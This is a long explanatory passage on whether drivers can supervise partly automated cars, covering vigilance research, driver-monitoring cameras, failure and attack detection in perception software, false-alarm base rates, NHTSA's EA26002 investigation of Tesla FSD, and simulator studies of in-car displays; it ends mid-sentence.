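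The real margins are a little tighter, because the car keeps moving sideways while the driver corrects it. A car drifting at sideways speed *v* travels a further *v*²/2*a* before a sideways acceleration *a* stops the drift. With a fairly gentle correction of 1 metre per second squared, that distance is less than 5 centimetres at the slower drift and half a metre at the faster one. To stay in the lane at 1 metre per second, the driver would have to begin correcting within 0.4 seconds, but the fastest study average that Liang and colleagues report is 0.69 seconds. A harder swerve would need less room but could overshoot into the lane on the other side.

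The calculation also assumes a steady drift, but a small, constant steering error makes the car move sideways faster and faster. Suppose it accelerates sideways at 0.2 metres per second squared. It again reaches the line in three seconds, but it moves only 10 centimetres in the first second and half a metre in the third. The movement is therefore hardest to notice at the start, when it is easiest to correct. A driver who takes a second or more to notice it has at most two seconds left to react.

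### Why watching fails

Psychologists knew that people are poor at watching for rare events long before cars could steer themselves. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth was studying why radar operators missed signals. He asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. Within the first half-hour of a two-hour session, they began to miss more of the double steps. Cabrall and colleagues cite Mackworth's work at the start of a decades-long line of research on the risks of asking people to monitor processes that mostly run successfully.

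Simulator studies have found a similar decline in drivers who monitor partly automated cars. Researchers disagree about the cause. Constant monitoring may exhaust drivers' attention, or drivers may have too little to do and stop paying attention. An extra task might keep a bored driver alert but would add to the burden on an exhausted one.

People also miss targets more often when the targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. When targets are rare, people tend to give up sooner and answer "nothing there". Driving differs from searching a series of pictures, so the percentages don't carry over to the road. But searching for an unknown fault that occurs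 once in several hours is unlikely to be easier than searching for a known object that appears in one picture in a hundred.

A driver can expect the automation to work without being careless. Someone who has watched a car brake correctly 999 times can reasonably put the chance of failure next time at about one in a thousand. Taking over at every slight doubt would nearly always mean interrupting a car that was about to brake anyway. But the thousandth case may look exactly like the others until it is too late.

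Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people with the parts the designers could not automate, including watching the machine. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* applies her idea to driving, arguing that drivers become less attentive and less able to resume control as automation improves.

A more reliable machine may improve safety by less than its own record suggests, because its drivers may miss a larger share of the remaining failures. Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, point out that the rate of failures with consequences is the machine's failure rate multiplied by the share that the supervisor fails to correct. In an invented example, a fleet has 100 dangerous failures a year and its drivers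 miss 5% of them, which leaves five uncorrected. An improved system has only ten failures, but its drivers have grown used to it and miss 30%, which leaves three. Dangerous failures have fallen by 90%, but uncorrected ones have fallen by only 40%. The improved system would still leave fewer uncorrected failures than the old one as long as drivers missed fewer than half of the ten.

Declining attention explains the mistakes of drivers who look away or stop taking things in, but it is a poor explanation for those of the people on the test track, whose eyes were on the road. They misjudged what the car would do, and they might well have done so at the start of the drive if they had trusted the car as much then.

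### What a camera can tell about the driver

Many cars now monitor the driver with a camera, sensors in the steering wheel or both. A camera can track the direction of the head and often the eyes, and detect closed eyelids or a slumped posture. This monitoring is useful because drivers look at the road less and at their phones more when partial automation is on, and simulator research has linked looking away from the centre of the road to crashes. A camera might have detected the safety driver in Tempe watching her phone, or George McGee reaching for his.

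A camera watching the driver can't tell what the driver has understood. People can shift their attention without moving their eyes, which Kotseruba and Tsotsos describe as covert attention, and they also pick up some information from peripheral vision. Experienced drivers can keep a car in its lane using peripheral vision alone, although they react slowly to hazards that way. A camera-based system may therefore classify a driver as inattentive when they are aware of a hazard off to one side, or as attentive when they are staring at the road but thinking about something else.

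Some researchers have tried to improve on this by checking whether the driver looks at the right things. Gerling Konrad and colleagues recorded seven people acting as safety drivers over 25 laps of a route in Sydney. An infrared camera measured which way each driver's head was turned, while the car's cameras and lidar located nearby vehicles and pedestrians. At a busy junction, software counted how many of these were in the driver's likely field of view, counting those at its edge as half. It then sorted the laps into 15 with regular attention and 10 with low attention.

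The system did not track eye movements, so a driver who glanced sideways without turning their head could lose credit for attention. The sorting method always splits the data into two groups, so it would have labelled some laps "low" even if every driver had been attentive. The researchers observed attention falling as drivers got used to the technology, which fits the other evidence, but seven drivers are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

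The list of objects is a bigger problem for silent failures, because it contains only what the car has detected. If the car misses a pedestrian, the driver's score is the same whether or not they look at that pedestrian. The method therefore can't measure whether drivers look at the objects for which their supervision is most needed.

Even perfect eye tracking could not reveal that the car had misread the infrared speed sign. On the test track, an eye tracker would have recorded the drivers looking at the stationary car, but not whether they were preparing to brake or expecting their own car to do it.

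Many steering-wheel sensors detect a driver's hands by the slight turning force they apply. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, which draws on interviews with users, one driver found it hard to apply enough force for Tesla's Autopilot to detect without switching it off by accident. Another said that if a different system, Full Self-Driving Beta, jerks the wheel while the driver is holding it, the driver's grip automatically disengages the system. This can help when the steering suddenly goes wrong, because the driver resists before working out what has happened, but it doesn't help when the car fails to brake.

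Monitoring drivers can also cause a handover, returning control to a driver the system has classed as inattentive. One user who had forgotten to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone said that the car beeped and then "it'll kick you out".

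## Can a system warn of a failure it has not detected?

A camera pointed at the driver can't show that the car has misread a sign, so the car's own software would have to detect the error. The software doesn't have the correct readings to check against, but it can compare parts of its data with each other, with its training data or with a map, and treat a mismatch as a possible error. If a wrong reading produces no mismatch, the software gives no warning.

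A car can't warn of a specific error it hasn't detected. It can sometimes warn that errors are likely, for instance when a camera is pointing into the sun. Tesla's degradation detection, which NHTSA is investigating, works this way.

### Confidence

The simplest check uses the network's confidence. A sign-reading network produces a score for each possible label, and a standard formula turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose the scores are 6 for a 100 sign, 2 for a 60 sign and 1 for no sign at all. The formula raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 403, 7.4 and 2.7, and divides each result by the total, so the 100 sign gets about 98%. If the top label's percentage fell below a threshold, say 70%, the car could discard the reading or alert the driver.

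This helps when a branch half hides a sign or rain blurs it, because several labels then get similar scores. It does little against the infrared pattern on the roadworks sign, because the attacker chose that pattern to raise the score for 100, and a more effective attack raises it further. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled*, generated pictures that look like static or abstract patterns to people but that a network labelled as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence.

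Engineers can calibrate the confidence percentages so that about 90% of the readings with 90% confidence are right. But calibration describes an average over many ordinary pictures, so an attacker can still succeed with a single unusual one.

Missed objects are a harder problem. The network assigns confidence scores only to objects it detects, so a pedestrian it misses has no low score that could serve as a warning, except perhaps that of a weak candidate the software has already discarded.

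A car can also run several networks and check whether their outputs agree, although networks with similar designs and training data tend to make similar mistakes. On the dirty road, a second version of OpenPilot's lane detector would often have made the same error as the first.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Software can also measure how far a new input lies from earlier data. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check in a simulated car whose lidar measures distance in 72 directions. The software uses the average distance in each direction and how the distances usually vary together, both calculated from clean data, to score how far each new scan departs from the usual pattern. The score rises if, for example, ten neighbouring beams suddenly measure 4 metres on an otherwise open road.

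An unusual scan may still be accurate. A lorry that cuts in 4 metres ahead would also fill a block of beams with short distances, and almost any detector would register a carnival float as unusual. A false input may also look ordinary. A well-made infrared 100 looks like thousands of other 100 signs in the car's camera image, so the check is unlikely to flag it. This method is better suited to detecting a lens covered in snow or a sensor that someone is blinding.

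The usual laboratory scores can make these detectors look closer to ready than they are. One common method sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar pictures, then counts how many unfamiliar ones it catches. The other 5% of familiar pictures cause false alarms, which for a camera taking 20 pictures a second means one every second on average. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce one every 50 seconds, or every 1.4 km at 100 km/h. In practice, false alarms would come in clusters because successive pictures are similar. Software can wait for several bad pictures in a row before alerting anyone, but a vehicle at that speed travels 28 metres during each second of waiting.

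### Agreement between sensors

In a car with several kinds of sensor, software can list the objects each sensor has found, convert the lists to common coordinates and match the entries. If radar reports a stationary car 60 metres ahead and the camera shows nothing there, at least one of them is wrong. The main advantage over the checks above is that this comparison can expose an error even when the camera network is fully confident. Lidar spoofing or glare on a camera may show up as a disagreement even if neither sensor registers a fault.

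But the disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong. With two sensors, the car must either trust one by default or treat every mismatch as a possible hazard. The second option would cause a lot of needless braking, because radar also picks up echoes from bridges and metal road plates. A third sensor allows a majority vote, which works unless the same condition affects two of them. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* claims that glare, fog and dust have little effect on radar or lidar. That is about right for radar, but it overstates how well lidar works in fog and dust, which scatter laser light too.

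Sensors can also share a fault unrelated to the weather. If the software corrects all their data using the same false position or the same wrong clock, they may agree perfectly and all be wrong. Some readings can come from only one sensor. Radar and lidar can locate a speed sign, but they generally can't read the number on it, so neither can reveal that the camera has misread it as 100.

### Time, maps and physics

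Tracking software ignores many brief errors because real objects persist and move smoothly. It can also flag a possible error when a car ahead vanishes although nothing has passed in front of it. But tracking can help an attacker when the errors last longer. Zhang and colleagues note that once tracking software accepts a false object, it fills the gaps between the pictures in which the attack succeeds, so an intermittent attack can become continuous.

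A map can catch a reading that is implausible for the road. If the car reads a genuine motorway 100 sign as 30, the map's limit of 100 contradicts it. In the roadworks case, the same check would do harm, because the map probably holds the motorway's normal limit. The false reading of 100 would match the map, and the true reading of 60 would have been flagged. Temporary changes are where a car most needs to rely on the sign over its map, unless someone has updated the map with the roadworks.

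Physics provides some of the most dependable checks. Wasif and colleagues compare the curvature of the path the car should follow with that of its actual path, which they calculate by dividing its rate of turn by its speed. On a straight road, the car should barely turn. If it is travelling at 25 metres per second and turning at 3 degrees per second, it is following a curve with a radius of about 480 metres, and something has gone wrong. The check can catch a failing steering motor or an intruder who alters commands on their way to the wheels.

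But a car can also follow a bad plan accurately. On the dirty road, lane-centring software drew the lane in the wrong place and the car steered accordingly, so its movement would have matched the plan. Wasif and colleagues take the intended curve from the geometry of the route, which could in principle reveal such an error, but only if that geometry were accurate to well within a lane's width.

Wheel sensors and motion sensors can check a satellite position in the same way. Suppose the car tolerates a difference of up to 0.1 metres per second between the movement these sensors measure and the movement implied by the satellite position. An attacker who shifts the false position by 0.09 metres per second stays under the limit, and after 11 seconds the position is wrong by about a metre. Comparing total movement over a longer period would help, but estimates from wheel and motion sensors also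 drift, so the tolerance has to grow with time.

### Combined checks and informed attackers

Wasif and colleagues combine three of these checks in one risk score: the curve comparison, the unfamiliar lidar scan and the time to collision with the most threatening object. The formula is

risk = 1 − (1 − *w*₁*r*₁)(1 − *w*₂*r*₂)(1 − *w*₃*r*₃)

where each *r* is one check's reading, from 0 to 1, and each *w* is its weight. The software learns the weights, which add up to 1. When the score passes a threshold, the car adjusts its own steering or speed, and a person can override it at any time.

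The researchers describe one high-confidence anomaly as enough to raise the score, but how far it rises depends on that check's weight. If all three weights are a third, a single check at its maximum produces a score of 0.33, and all three at their maximum produce only 0.70. No single check could then reach a threshold of 0.5. This is a practical problem for anyone who sets the threshold, because many hidden failures would show up in one check at most. The time-to-collision check is further limited because it can measure the distance only to an object that the car has detected.

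They tested the system in simulation against two attacks, each in five-second bursts every 30 seconds. In one, an intruder altered the steering or acceleration commands by up to half their full range. In the other, false lidar data created an obstacle 4 metres ahead. An attack counted as successful if the car crashed or left the road within three seconds of a burst. The success rates were 34% for altered commands and 11% for the false obstacle. The researchers report that these results were better than those of the methods they compared it with.

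These figures measure how well the whole car coped, not how often it detected an attack or raised a false alarm. The false obstacle was also less than 5 metres away, where Zhang and colleagues think real lidar attacks are hardest. Neither attack adapted to the defence. The command attacks began at random moments, and the false obstacle always appeared at about the same distance.

An attacker who knows about a detector can search for a perturbation that both fools the network and keeps the detector's score below its threshold. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) used this method to defeat all ten published detectors they tested. They worked with small digital images, and fooling a camera, a radar and a map at once on a real road is much harder. Still, a detection rate measured against attackers who don't know about the detector is best treated as an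 upper limit on the rate against those who do.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector can produce alarms that are almost always false, because hidden failures are rare. Suppose a car has one hidden failure per 100,000 km, and its detector catches 95% of such failures but also gives one false alarm per 1,000 km. Over 100,000 km, the driver can expect 0.95 real alarms and 100 false ones, so only 0.95 / (0.95 + 100), or 0.94%, of the alarms are real.

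The table applies the same calculation to other false-alarm rates, for someone who drives 15,000 km a year.

| One false alarm per | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 15 | 0.94% |
| 10,000 km | 1.5 | 8.7% |
| 105,000 km | 0.14 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 km | 0.015 | 90% |

For half of the alarms to be real, false alarms must become about 105 times rarer. Catching more failures would barely help, since a detector that caught every failure but still gave one false alarm per 1,000 km would raise the share of real alarms only from 0.94% to 0.99%.

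Adding more checks can increase false alarms. If a car alerts the driver whenever any of five checks trips, and each gives a separate false alarm every 1,000 km on average, the driver hears one about every 200 km. Requiring two independent checks to agree would remove most false alarms but also some real ones. If each catches 95% of failures, the pair catches about 90%.

The 1% alarm is informative in that it raises the chance of a hidden failure in a given kilometre from one in 100,000 to about one in 106. Looking up takes almost no effort, so a perfectly rational driver would respond every time. But that driver would wait seven years on average for the first real alarm and respond to about 105 false ones before it.

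Few people would keep responding for that long. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about nine in ten people in a laboratory task responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. Those alarms were true far more often than one time in a hundred, and a driver has more at stake than someone in a laboratory. But if drivers responded to only one alarm in five, a detector that catches 95% of failures would lead to action in 19% of them.

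When a failure is hidden, the driver may also be unable to tell that a real alarm was real. If the car alerted the driver at the infrared sign, the driver would look up, see an ordinary 60 sign, perhaps brake, and find nothing wrong. The driver would probably remember it as another false alarm, and could then trust the alarms less than the 1% warrants.

Alarms are easier to believe in conditions where failures are common. If the same car had a hidden failure every 1,000 km in thick fog, with detection and false alarms unchanged, about half of the alarms in fog would be real. The driver could also see a reason for the alarm even when it was false. Fog and glare should therefore be among the conditions where a warning system works best.

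### Tesla's degradation detection

Tesla began moving its driver assistance from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. Tesla developed its degradation detection system as part of that change and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

Four crashes, including the fatal one on 28 November 2023, prompted NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD). *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* (CarComplaints.com) identifies the car in the fatal crash as a Model Y and the other three as Model 3s. Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. When the investigation opened in October 2024, it covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

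On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002. It issued two documents titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), one to close the earlier phase and one to open the new one. The upgraded investigation covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, which had caused one death and one injury.

In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which the system detected no problem or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

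Tesla concluded that the updated system, had it been installed, "may have affected 3 of the 9 incidents", which does not mean it would have prevented them. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla had also said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believed this could have led to under-reporting. The agency planned to examine six more recent incidents.

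Nine crashes is a small number for so many cars, and people crash in fog and glare too. NHTSA can't yet say how the risk compares, and in July it asked Tesla for the distance driven each month with each system. In any case, EA26002 concerns the narrower question of whether the car detects that its view is poor and alerts the driver in time.

Tesla's case for relying on cameras is partly about conflicting sensors. According to Jalopnik, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio, and that cameras and neural networks make sense because people drive with eyes and brains. *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), from the electric car news site Electrek, reports that Musk accepted in messages to the site's editor that high-resolution radar with vision would beat vision alone, but said that no such radar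 existed at the time. The editor replied that it did.

Musk has a point that a poor second sensor can do more harm than good by raising false alarms. But radar would be most useful as a cross-check in fog and dust, where cameras perform worst. Several cameras facing the same low sun can fail together, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

According to NHTSA, Tesla also told investors in April 2025 that a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" eliminates the camera degradation that glare causes. If it does, the car needs to warn about glare less often. The claim does not cover fog or dust.

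Some evidence suggests that Tesla can improve such systems through software. According to NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk*, NHTSA closed a separate investigation after six updates improved the detection of blocked cameras and others reduced missed blockages in rain and snow. The agency cited the low number and severity of incidents as its reason, so the decision does not certify the detector. A blocked lens is also an easier problem, because dirt stays in the same place in the picture while the scene moves.

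### What the regulator asked for in July

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, says the drivers in the nine crashes "may have been unaware" that conditions had impaired FSD or that intervening was their responsibility.

Several requests concern the trade-off between missed failures and false alarms. NHTSA asked for the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed detections for two versions of the detection software, the thresholds Tesla had chosen, and its reasons for any changes. It also asked about every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had led the system to miss more real problems. With these figures, outsiders could do the base-rate calculation for a real car. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red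 to yellow and removed its chime in 2024.

Tesla was also asked which poor-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise at all. The company can name only those it has found through testing or crashes, because it does not know about the rest.

The letter also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", above a video which stated that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A footnote on Tesla's website does say that FSD requires active supervision. A driver who believed that FSD could operate in all conditions would have less reason to treat fog itself as a warning.

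One request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA thinks is relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Electrek's editor thinks the document almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar catches situations cameras miss, but he was going by the title and acknowledges that he doesn't know what is in it.

Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the crashes, driver alerts, the radar document and reductions in false alarms. The numbers of correct and false detections were still due in August. An engineering analysis is usually the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*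 (2026) described the investigation in the present tense, and its timeline listed neither outcome.

### Seeing the fog but not the failure

Drivers can't judge the camera's view from their own, though it seems fair to expect them to take extra care in fog or low sun. A driver can lower the sun visor or move their head, while the camera stays fixed behind the glass. A thin smear in front of the lens may do no harm until the sun lights it up. At other times the camera works well in light that makes the driver squint.

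NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions that the car can compensate for. Wipers can handle ordinary rain, headlights can handle darkness, and exposure settings can handle some glare. The driver sees the rain or glare but cannot tell whether the car has compensated for it.

Fog may also impair the camera without changing how the car drives. Suppose it gradually cuts the distance at which the camera can detect a stopped car from 150 metres to 40. On an empty road, the car steers and holds its speed as before, so a driver who has watched it handle fog for twenty minutes sees no change until there is an obstacle ahead. A driver mentioned in Digital Trends said that FSD failed to slow down for a railway crossing in fog, and that he swerved only at the last moment.

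A detection system can even make the failures it misses more surprising, because drivers who know about it may take its silence as a sign that the cameras have a clear view. If the cameras lose their view in 20 of 1,000 drives into low sun, and the system detects 10 of those failures with no false alarms, it will stay silent on 990 drives. The cameras will have lost their view in 10 of them. Silence therefore lowers the probability of a lost view only from 2% to about 1%, but a driver could easily read it as an all-clear.

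Late alerts are not much better. A car travelling at 90 km/h needs about 45 metres to stop under hard braking on a dry road. A driver who takes the average 2.72 seconds to respond to a takeover request covers another 68 metres before braking. To avoid hitting a stopped car, the driver therefore needs the alert at least 113 metres away from it, or about 4.5 seconds before impact, and earlier still on a wet road. An alert one second before the crash might count as a successful detection in a table of results, although the driver could do almost nothing with it.

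NHTSA asked Tesla to break this time down for conditions in which FSD hands control back to the driver. The agency wants to know how long the system takes to detect an obscured view after it first appears, to decide whether to keep driving, to alert the driver, and to disengage after the alert.

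## What should a warning or display show the driver?

A car that can't detect its own error can still show what it has detected and its planned path. The driver may then spot the mistake, but only if they have something to compare the display with.

### Three kinds of message

A message can mean "take over now", "watch more closely" or "here is what the system detects or intends". Messages that depend less on the car detecting its own errors leave more for the driver to do.

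| Message | What the system must know | What the driver still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Take over now | That it has failed or soon will, early enough for a person to act | Regain control |
| Watch more closely | That errors have become more likely, or that the driver is not watching | Find the problem, if there is one, and decide whether to act |
| Here is what the system detects or intends | Nothing about its own errors | Keep comparing the display with the road, notice any mismatch and act |

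In the roadworks example, the car had no basis for requesting a takeover. If it had detected the traffic cones, it could still have prompted the driver to watch the speed limit. It could also have displayed "100" as soon as it read the sign, so that the driver could compare this with the real sign, which showed 60.

Displaying what the car detects avoids most of the false-alarm problem, because the driver doesn't have to respond to anything. Drivers in Zhang, Chen and Xiong's survey requested something close to this. But the driver has to keep checking the display, and people are bad at checking things that are nearly always right. A Level 3 driver who is reading emails won't see the display and needs a sound or vibration first. End-to-end software may have no list of detected objects to show, though it must at least produce a planned path.

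### An experiment with missing boxes

Wang and colleagues compared such displays during silent failures. Their 48 drivers sat in a moving simulator while a Level 2 car drove itself around a town. Some saw only the road. Others saw coloured boxes and labels around the objects the car had detected, a green line showing its planned path for the next three to five seconds, or both. The graphics appeared on the view ahead, as if projected onto the windscreen. Each driver saw one of these four views, either by day or by night, so each combination had only six drivers.

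Each participant faced six failures. Three involved hazards in plain view, such as a parked car pulling out or a construction zone, and three involved hazards that were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind an advertising board. The researchers had added the graphics to recorded drives. To stage a failure, they left out the box around the hazard, drew the planned path through the hazard, or did both, and no alarm sounded.

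Drivers took over in 186 of 218 events (about 85%). With 48 drivers and six failures each, there should have been 288 events, and the paper does not account for the other 70. Depending on what happened in those, the true rate could be from 65% to 89%. The drivers had also been through a practice failure, so they knew what to expect.

A takeover in this study did not necessarily mean a safe outcome. The simulation paused as soon as the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake by more than 10% of its travel. The researchers counted this as a success if it happened in the roughly ten seconds between the first sign of the hazard and the collision. On average, drivers acted 1.1 seconds before the car would have hit the hazard. At 50 km/h, an emergency stop on a dry road takes about the distance the car travels in one second, so many of the drivers counted as successful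 might still have crashed unless they steered around the hazard.

The boxes improved drivers' situation awareness, which the drivers rated themselves after each event on a questionnaire where the average was 5.2 and the highest score 7. Drivers who saw only the boxes gave ratings 0.61 points higher than drivers with no display (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 1.04) and 0.45 points higher than drivers who saw the boxes and the path together. Wang and colleagues suspect that the combined display was too cluttered. *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, by Manhua Wang, reports a similar result from a simulator study of 39 drivers, who preferred more information even though it may have slowed their response to hazards.

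The planned path mainly affected trust. Compared with no display, it raised trust by about 16 points on its own and about 21 with the boxes, on a scale where individual ratings ran from 0 to 91. Wang and colleagues treat this as a benefit. I am less sure, because more trust without clearly better takeovers could leave a driver worse off. The car had just failed to deal with a hazard, and drivers on the test track who trusted the automation most tended to respond latest.

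Darkness and hidden hazards made much more difference than the display did. Drivers took control 0.59 seconds later at night, and 1.06 seconds earlier when the hazard was in view from the start. In the researchers' statistical model, a driver with a 95% chance of taking control by day would have about a 56% chance in the same situation at night. The paper's discussion reports higher awareness at night, but its results show awareness 0.25 points lower.

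### Did better awareness lead to more takeovers?

The type of display had no statistically significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. Wang and colleagues argue that it helped indirectly, by raising awareness, which made a takeover more likely. They tested this with path analysis, which estimates each link in a proposed chain and multiplies the estimates to get the indirect effect. For the boxes, the link from display to awareness was 0.84 and the link from awareness to takeover was 0.51, in the model's own units, so the indirect effect was 0.43. The indirect effects of showing the path alone (0.33) and of the combined display (0.21) were also significant.

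The indirect effect can mislead on its own. For the planned path, a direct effect of −0.34 almost exactly cancels the indirect gain of 0.33. On these figures, fitting cars with a planned-path display would not change how often drivers take over, though the direct estimate is too uncertain to show that the path did any harm. For the boxes, the direct effect was close to zero and the total remains positive. But the plausible range for that direct effect was −0.68 to 0.70, so the experiment can't rule out a substantial effect in either direction.

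The evidence linking awareness to takeovers is also weaker than the evidence linking displays to awareness. The researchers could assign displays to drivers but not awareness, and drivers rated their awareness after they knew how the event had ended. A driver who had just braked for a pedestrian would naturally report having understood the situation, but one who had just hit a pedestrian might not. The researchers acknowledge that knowing the outcome can affect such ratings.

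They also recorded brain activity, and higher awareness ratings were associated with a weaker alpha rhythm near the back of the head, which other research links to visual attention. This suggests that the ratings are not purely hindsight, but the model that included them explained only about 5% of the variation in that rhythm. Higher awareness was not significantly linked to earlier muscle preparation for steering or braking.

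Even if awareness does cause earlier takeovers, the gain from the boxes is small. Each extra point of awareness was associated with a takeover 0.16 seconds earlier, so 0.61 points would bring the takeover forward by about a tenth of a second, or 1.3 metres at 50 km/h. With only 12 drivers per display, the experiment had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display, so the lack of a significant direct effect does not mean the displays are useless. There is reasonably good evidence that showing detected objects helps drivers understand the situation, but only weak evidence that it prevents crashes.

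The simulated boxes were also more reliable than real ones would be. On a real display, boxes may flicker, appear late or skip a parked car that poses no danger, and drivers would soon learn that most missing boxes don't matter. Wang and colleagues classed takeovers as errors when the automation had not failed, but they do not report how many occurred with each display, so we can't tell whether any display led drivers to take over from a car that was working properly.

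### What the driver can compare the display with

A missing box reveals an error only to a driver who can see what should be inside it. If a pedestrian is standing behind a parked van, the absence of a box looks correct to the driver. When the pedestrian steps out, the driver has to notice both the person and the missing box, and by then the person alone is reason enough to brake. The box helps most when the driver has already seen the pedestrian and wrongly assumes the car has too, roughly the mistake people made on the test track.

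Displaying the car's planned path can help the driver notice a failure earlier. At 50 km/h, the driver of a car that has failed to detect a stop sign has just under two seconds to notice that it isn't braking. A displayed path covering the next five seconds of travel would cross the stop line when the car was still 69 metres away, which would give the driver about four seconds. A three-second path would cross it at 42 metres and add almost no time. The driver would also have to be looking at the display and know that the path should end at the stop line.

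Other failures give the driver less to compare.

| Failure | What the display shows | What the driver can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian in full view | No box | The pedestrian |
| 60 sign read as 100 | "100" | The sign, if the display changes before the car passes it |
| False satellite position, on a marked road | On a map, a car in the correct lane; on the windscreen, a path that leads off-centre | The lane lines |
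| False satellite position, on open water | A vessel on course | Nothing in view |
| Phantom obstacle | A box on an empty road | The road, which may only appear empty |

When a car's satellite position is false, a map drawn from that position looks right, but a path drawn on the windscreen from the car's actual steering might reveal the problem. If the car is drifting left at 0.3 metres per second, a five-second path ends 1.5 metres too far left, which a driver might notice against the lane lines. At a drift of 0.09 metres per second, which the car's own checks could miss, a five-second path at 50 km/h ends 69 metres ahead and is only 45 centimetres off. A slightly misaligned projector could produce the same offset.

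A phantom obstacle seems easier to catch in clear daylight, when a box with nothing in it is good evidence of an error. In fog or at night, the driver can't easily tell a phantom from a real object that only the car's lidar or radar can detect, and warning of such objects is one of the main reasons to have the display. The driver also has to respond to a phantom in the opposite way from usual, by stopping the car from braking, and risks hitting something real if wrong. Wang and colleagues tested only missed objects and conflicting paths, so how drivers would handle a phantom or a false position is still guesswork.

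Explanations have the same weakness. If a false lidar echo makes a car brake, the car might display "braking for obstacle", which accurately describes its reasoning but misleads the driver about the road. This might be why Li and colleagues, at Penn State, found that the benefit of explanations seemed to depend on the type of attack. In their Level 3 simulator, each driver experienced different levels of automation reliability, while the type of attack and the explanation varied between drivers. Their poster abstract gives no figures and does not identify which attacks explanations helped with. Explanations may help most when drivers can check them against the road.

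### Early warnings to watch the road

An advisory warning prompts the driver to pay attention before the car needs them to take over. Pakdamanian, Kraus and colleagues (2022), in *Enjoy the Ride Consciously with CAWA*, describe an earlier study in which a sound came 20 seconds before the takeover request. With this warning, drivers put aside other activities sooner and looked at the road more closely.

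In a Level 3 simulator, Pakdamanian and colleagues gave drivers an advisory warning about 40 seconds before each takeover request, which came about five seconds before the hazard. In one session, the warning was always spoken. In the other, its form depended on what the driver was doing: a text message for someone playing a game on their phone, a vibrating seat for someone watching a film, a spoken message for someone reading, and a symbol on the windscreen for someone in conversation.

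The 19 drivers included in the analysis failed to take over safely in only 4 of 456 genuine requests. They reacted faster and stayed closer to the centre of the lane when the warning was matched to their activity. On average, about 88% of them were looking at the road between the advisory warning and the takeover. Both sessions included advisory warnings, so the experiment can't show how much better either way of delivering them is than no advisory warning. The drivers also had 32 takeover requests in about two hours, including some deliberate false alarms, so they had good reason to expect another.

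Some drivers wanted to know why they were being warned, but the message was only a request to pay attention, and the seat vibration conveyed even less. One driver could not tell from the vibration where to look or what to do. Four found the matched warnings disruptive, too pressuring or too urgent. A short reason such as "low sun" or "roadworks" would show the driver where to look, provided the car can identify the reason.

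Early warnings give drivers useful extra time. Pakdamanian and colleagues cite research in which drivers responded 0.27 seconds later for each extra second they had, so they kept nearly three-quarters of any time gained. But in Pakdamanian and colleagues' own experiment, the advisory warning came about a kilometre before the hazard. A car could warn that early of mapped roadworks, reported fog or a stretch of road that faces the setting sun, but not of a pedestrian behind a van or a pattern of light on one particular sign.

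### Warnings about cyberattacks

If a car can detect signs of a cyberattack, its maker has to decide whether the warning should mention the attack or only tell the driver what to do. Wang, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *A simulator study assessing the effectiveness of training and warning systems*, tested warnings that gave no cause. Their 32 young drivers drove manually and experienced three simulated cyberattacks: a siren with no emergency vehicle nearby, flashing dashboard lights, and a car that began weaving between lanes. About five seconds after each attack began, half of the drivers received a warning.

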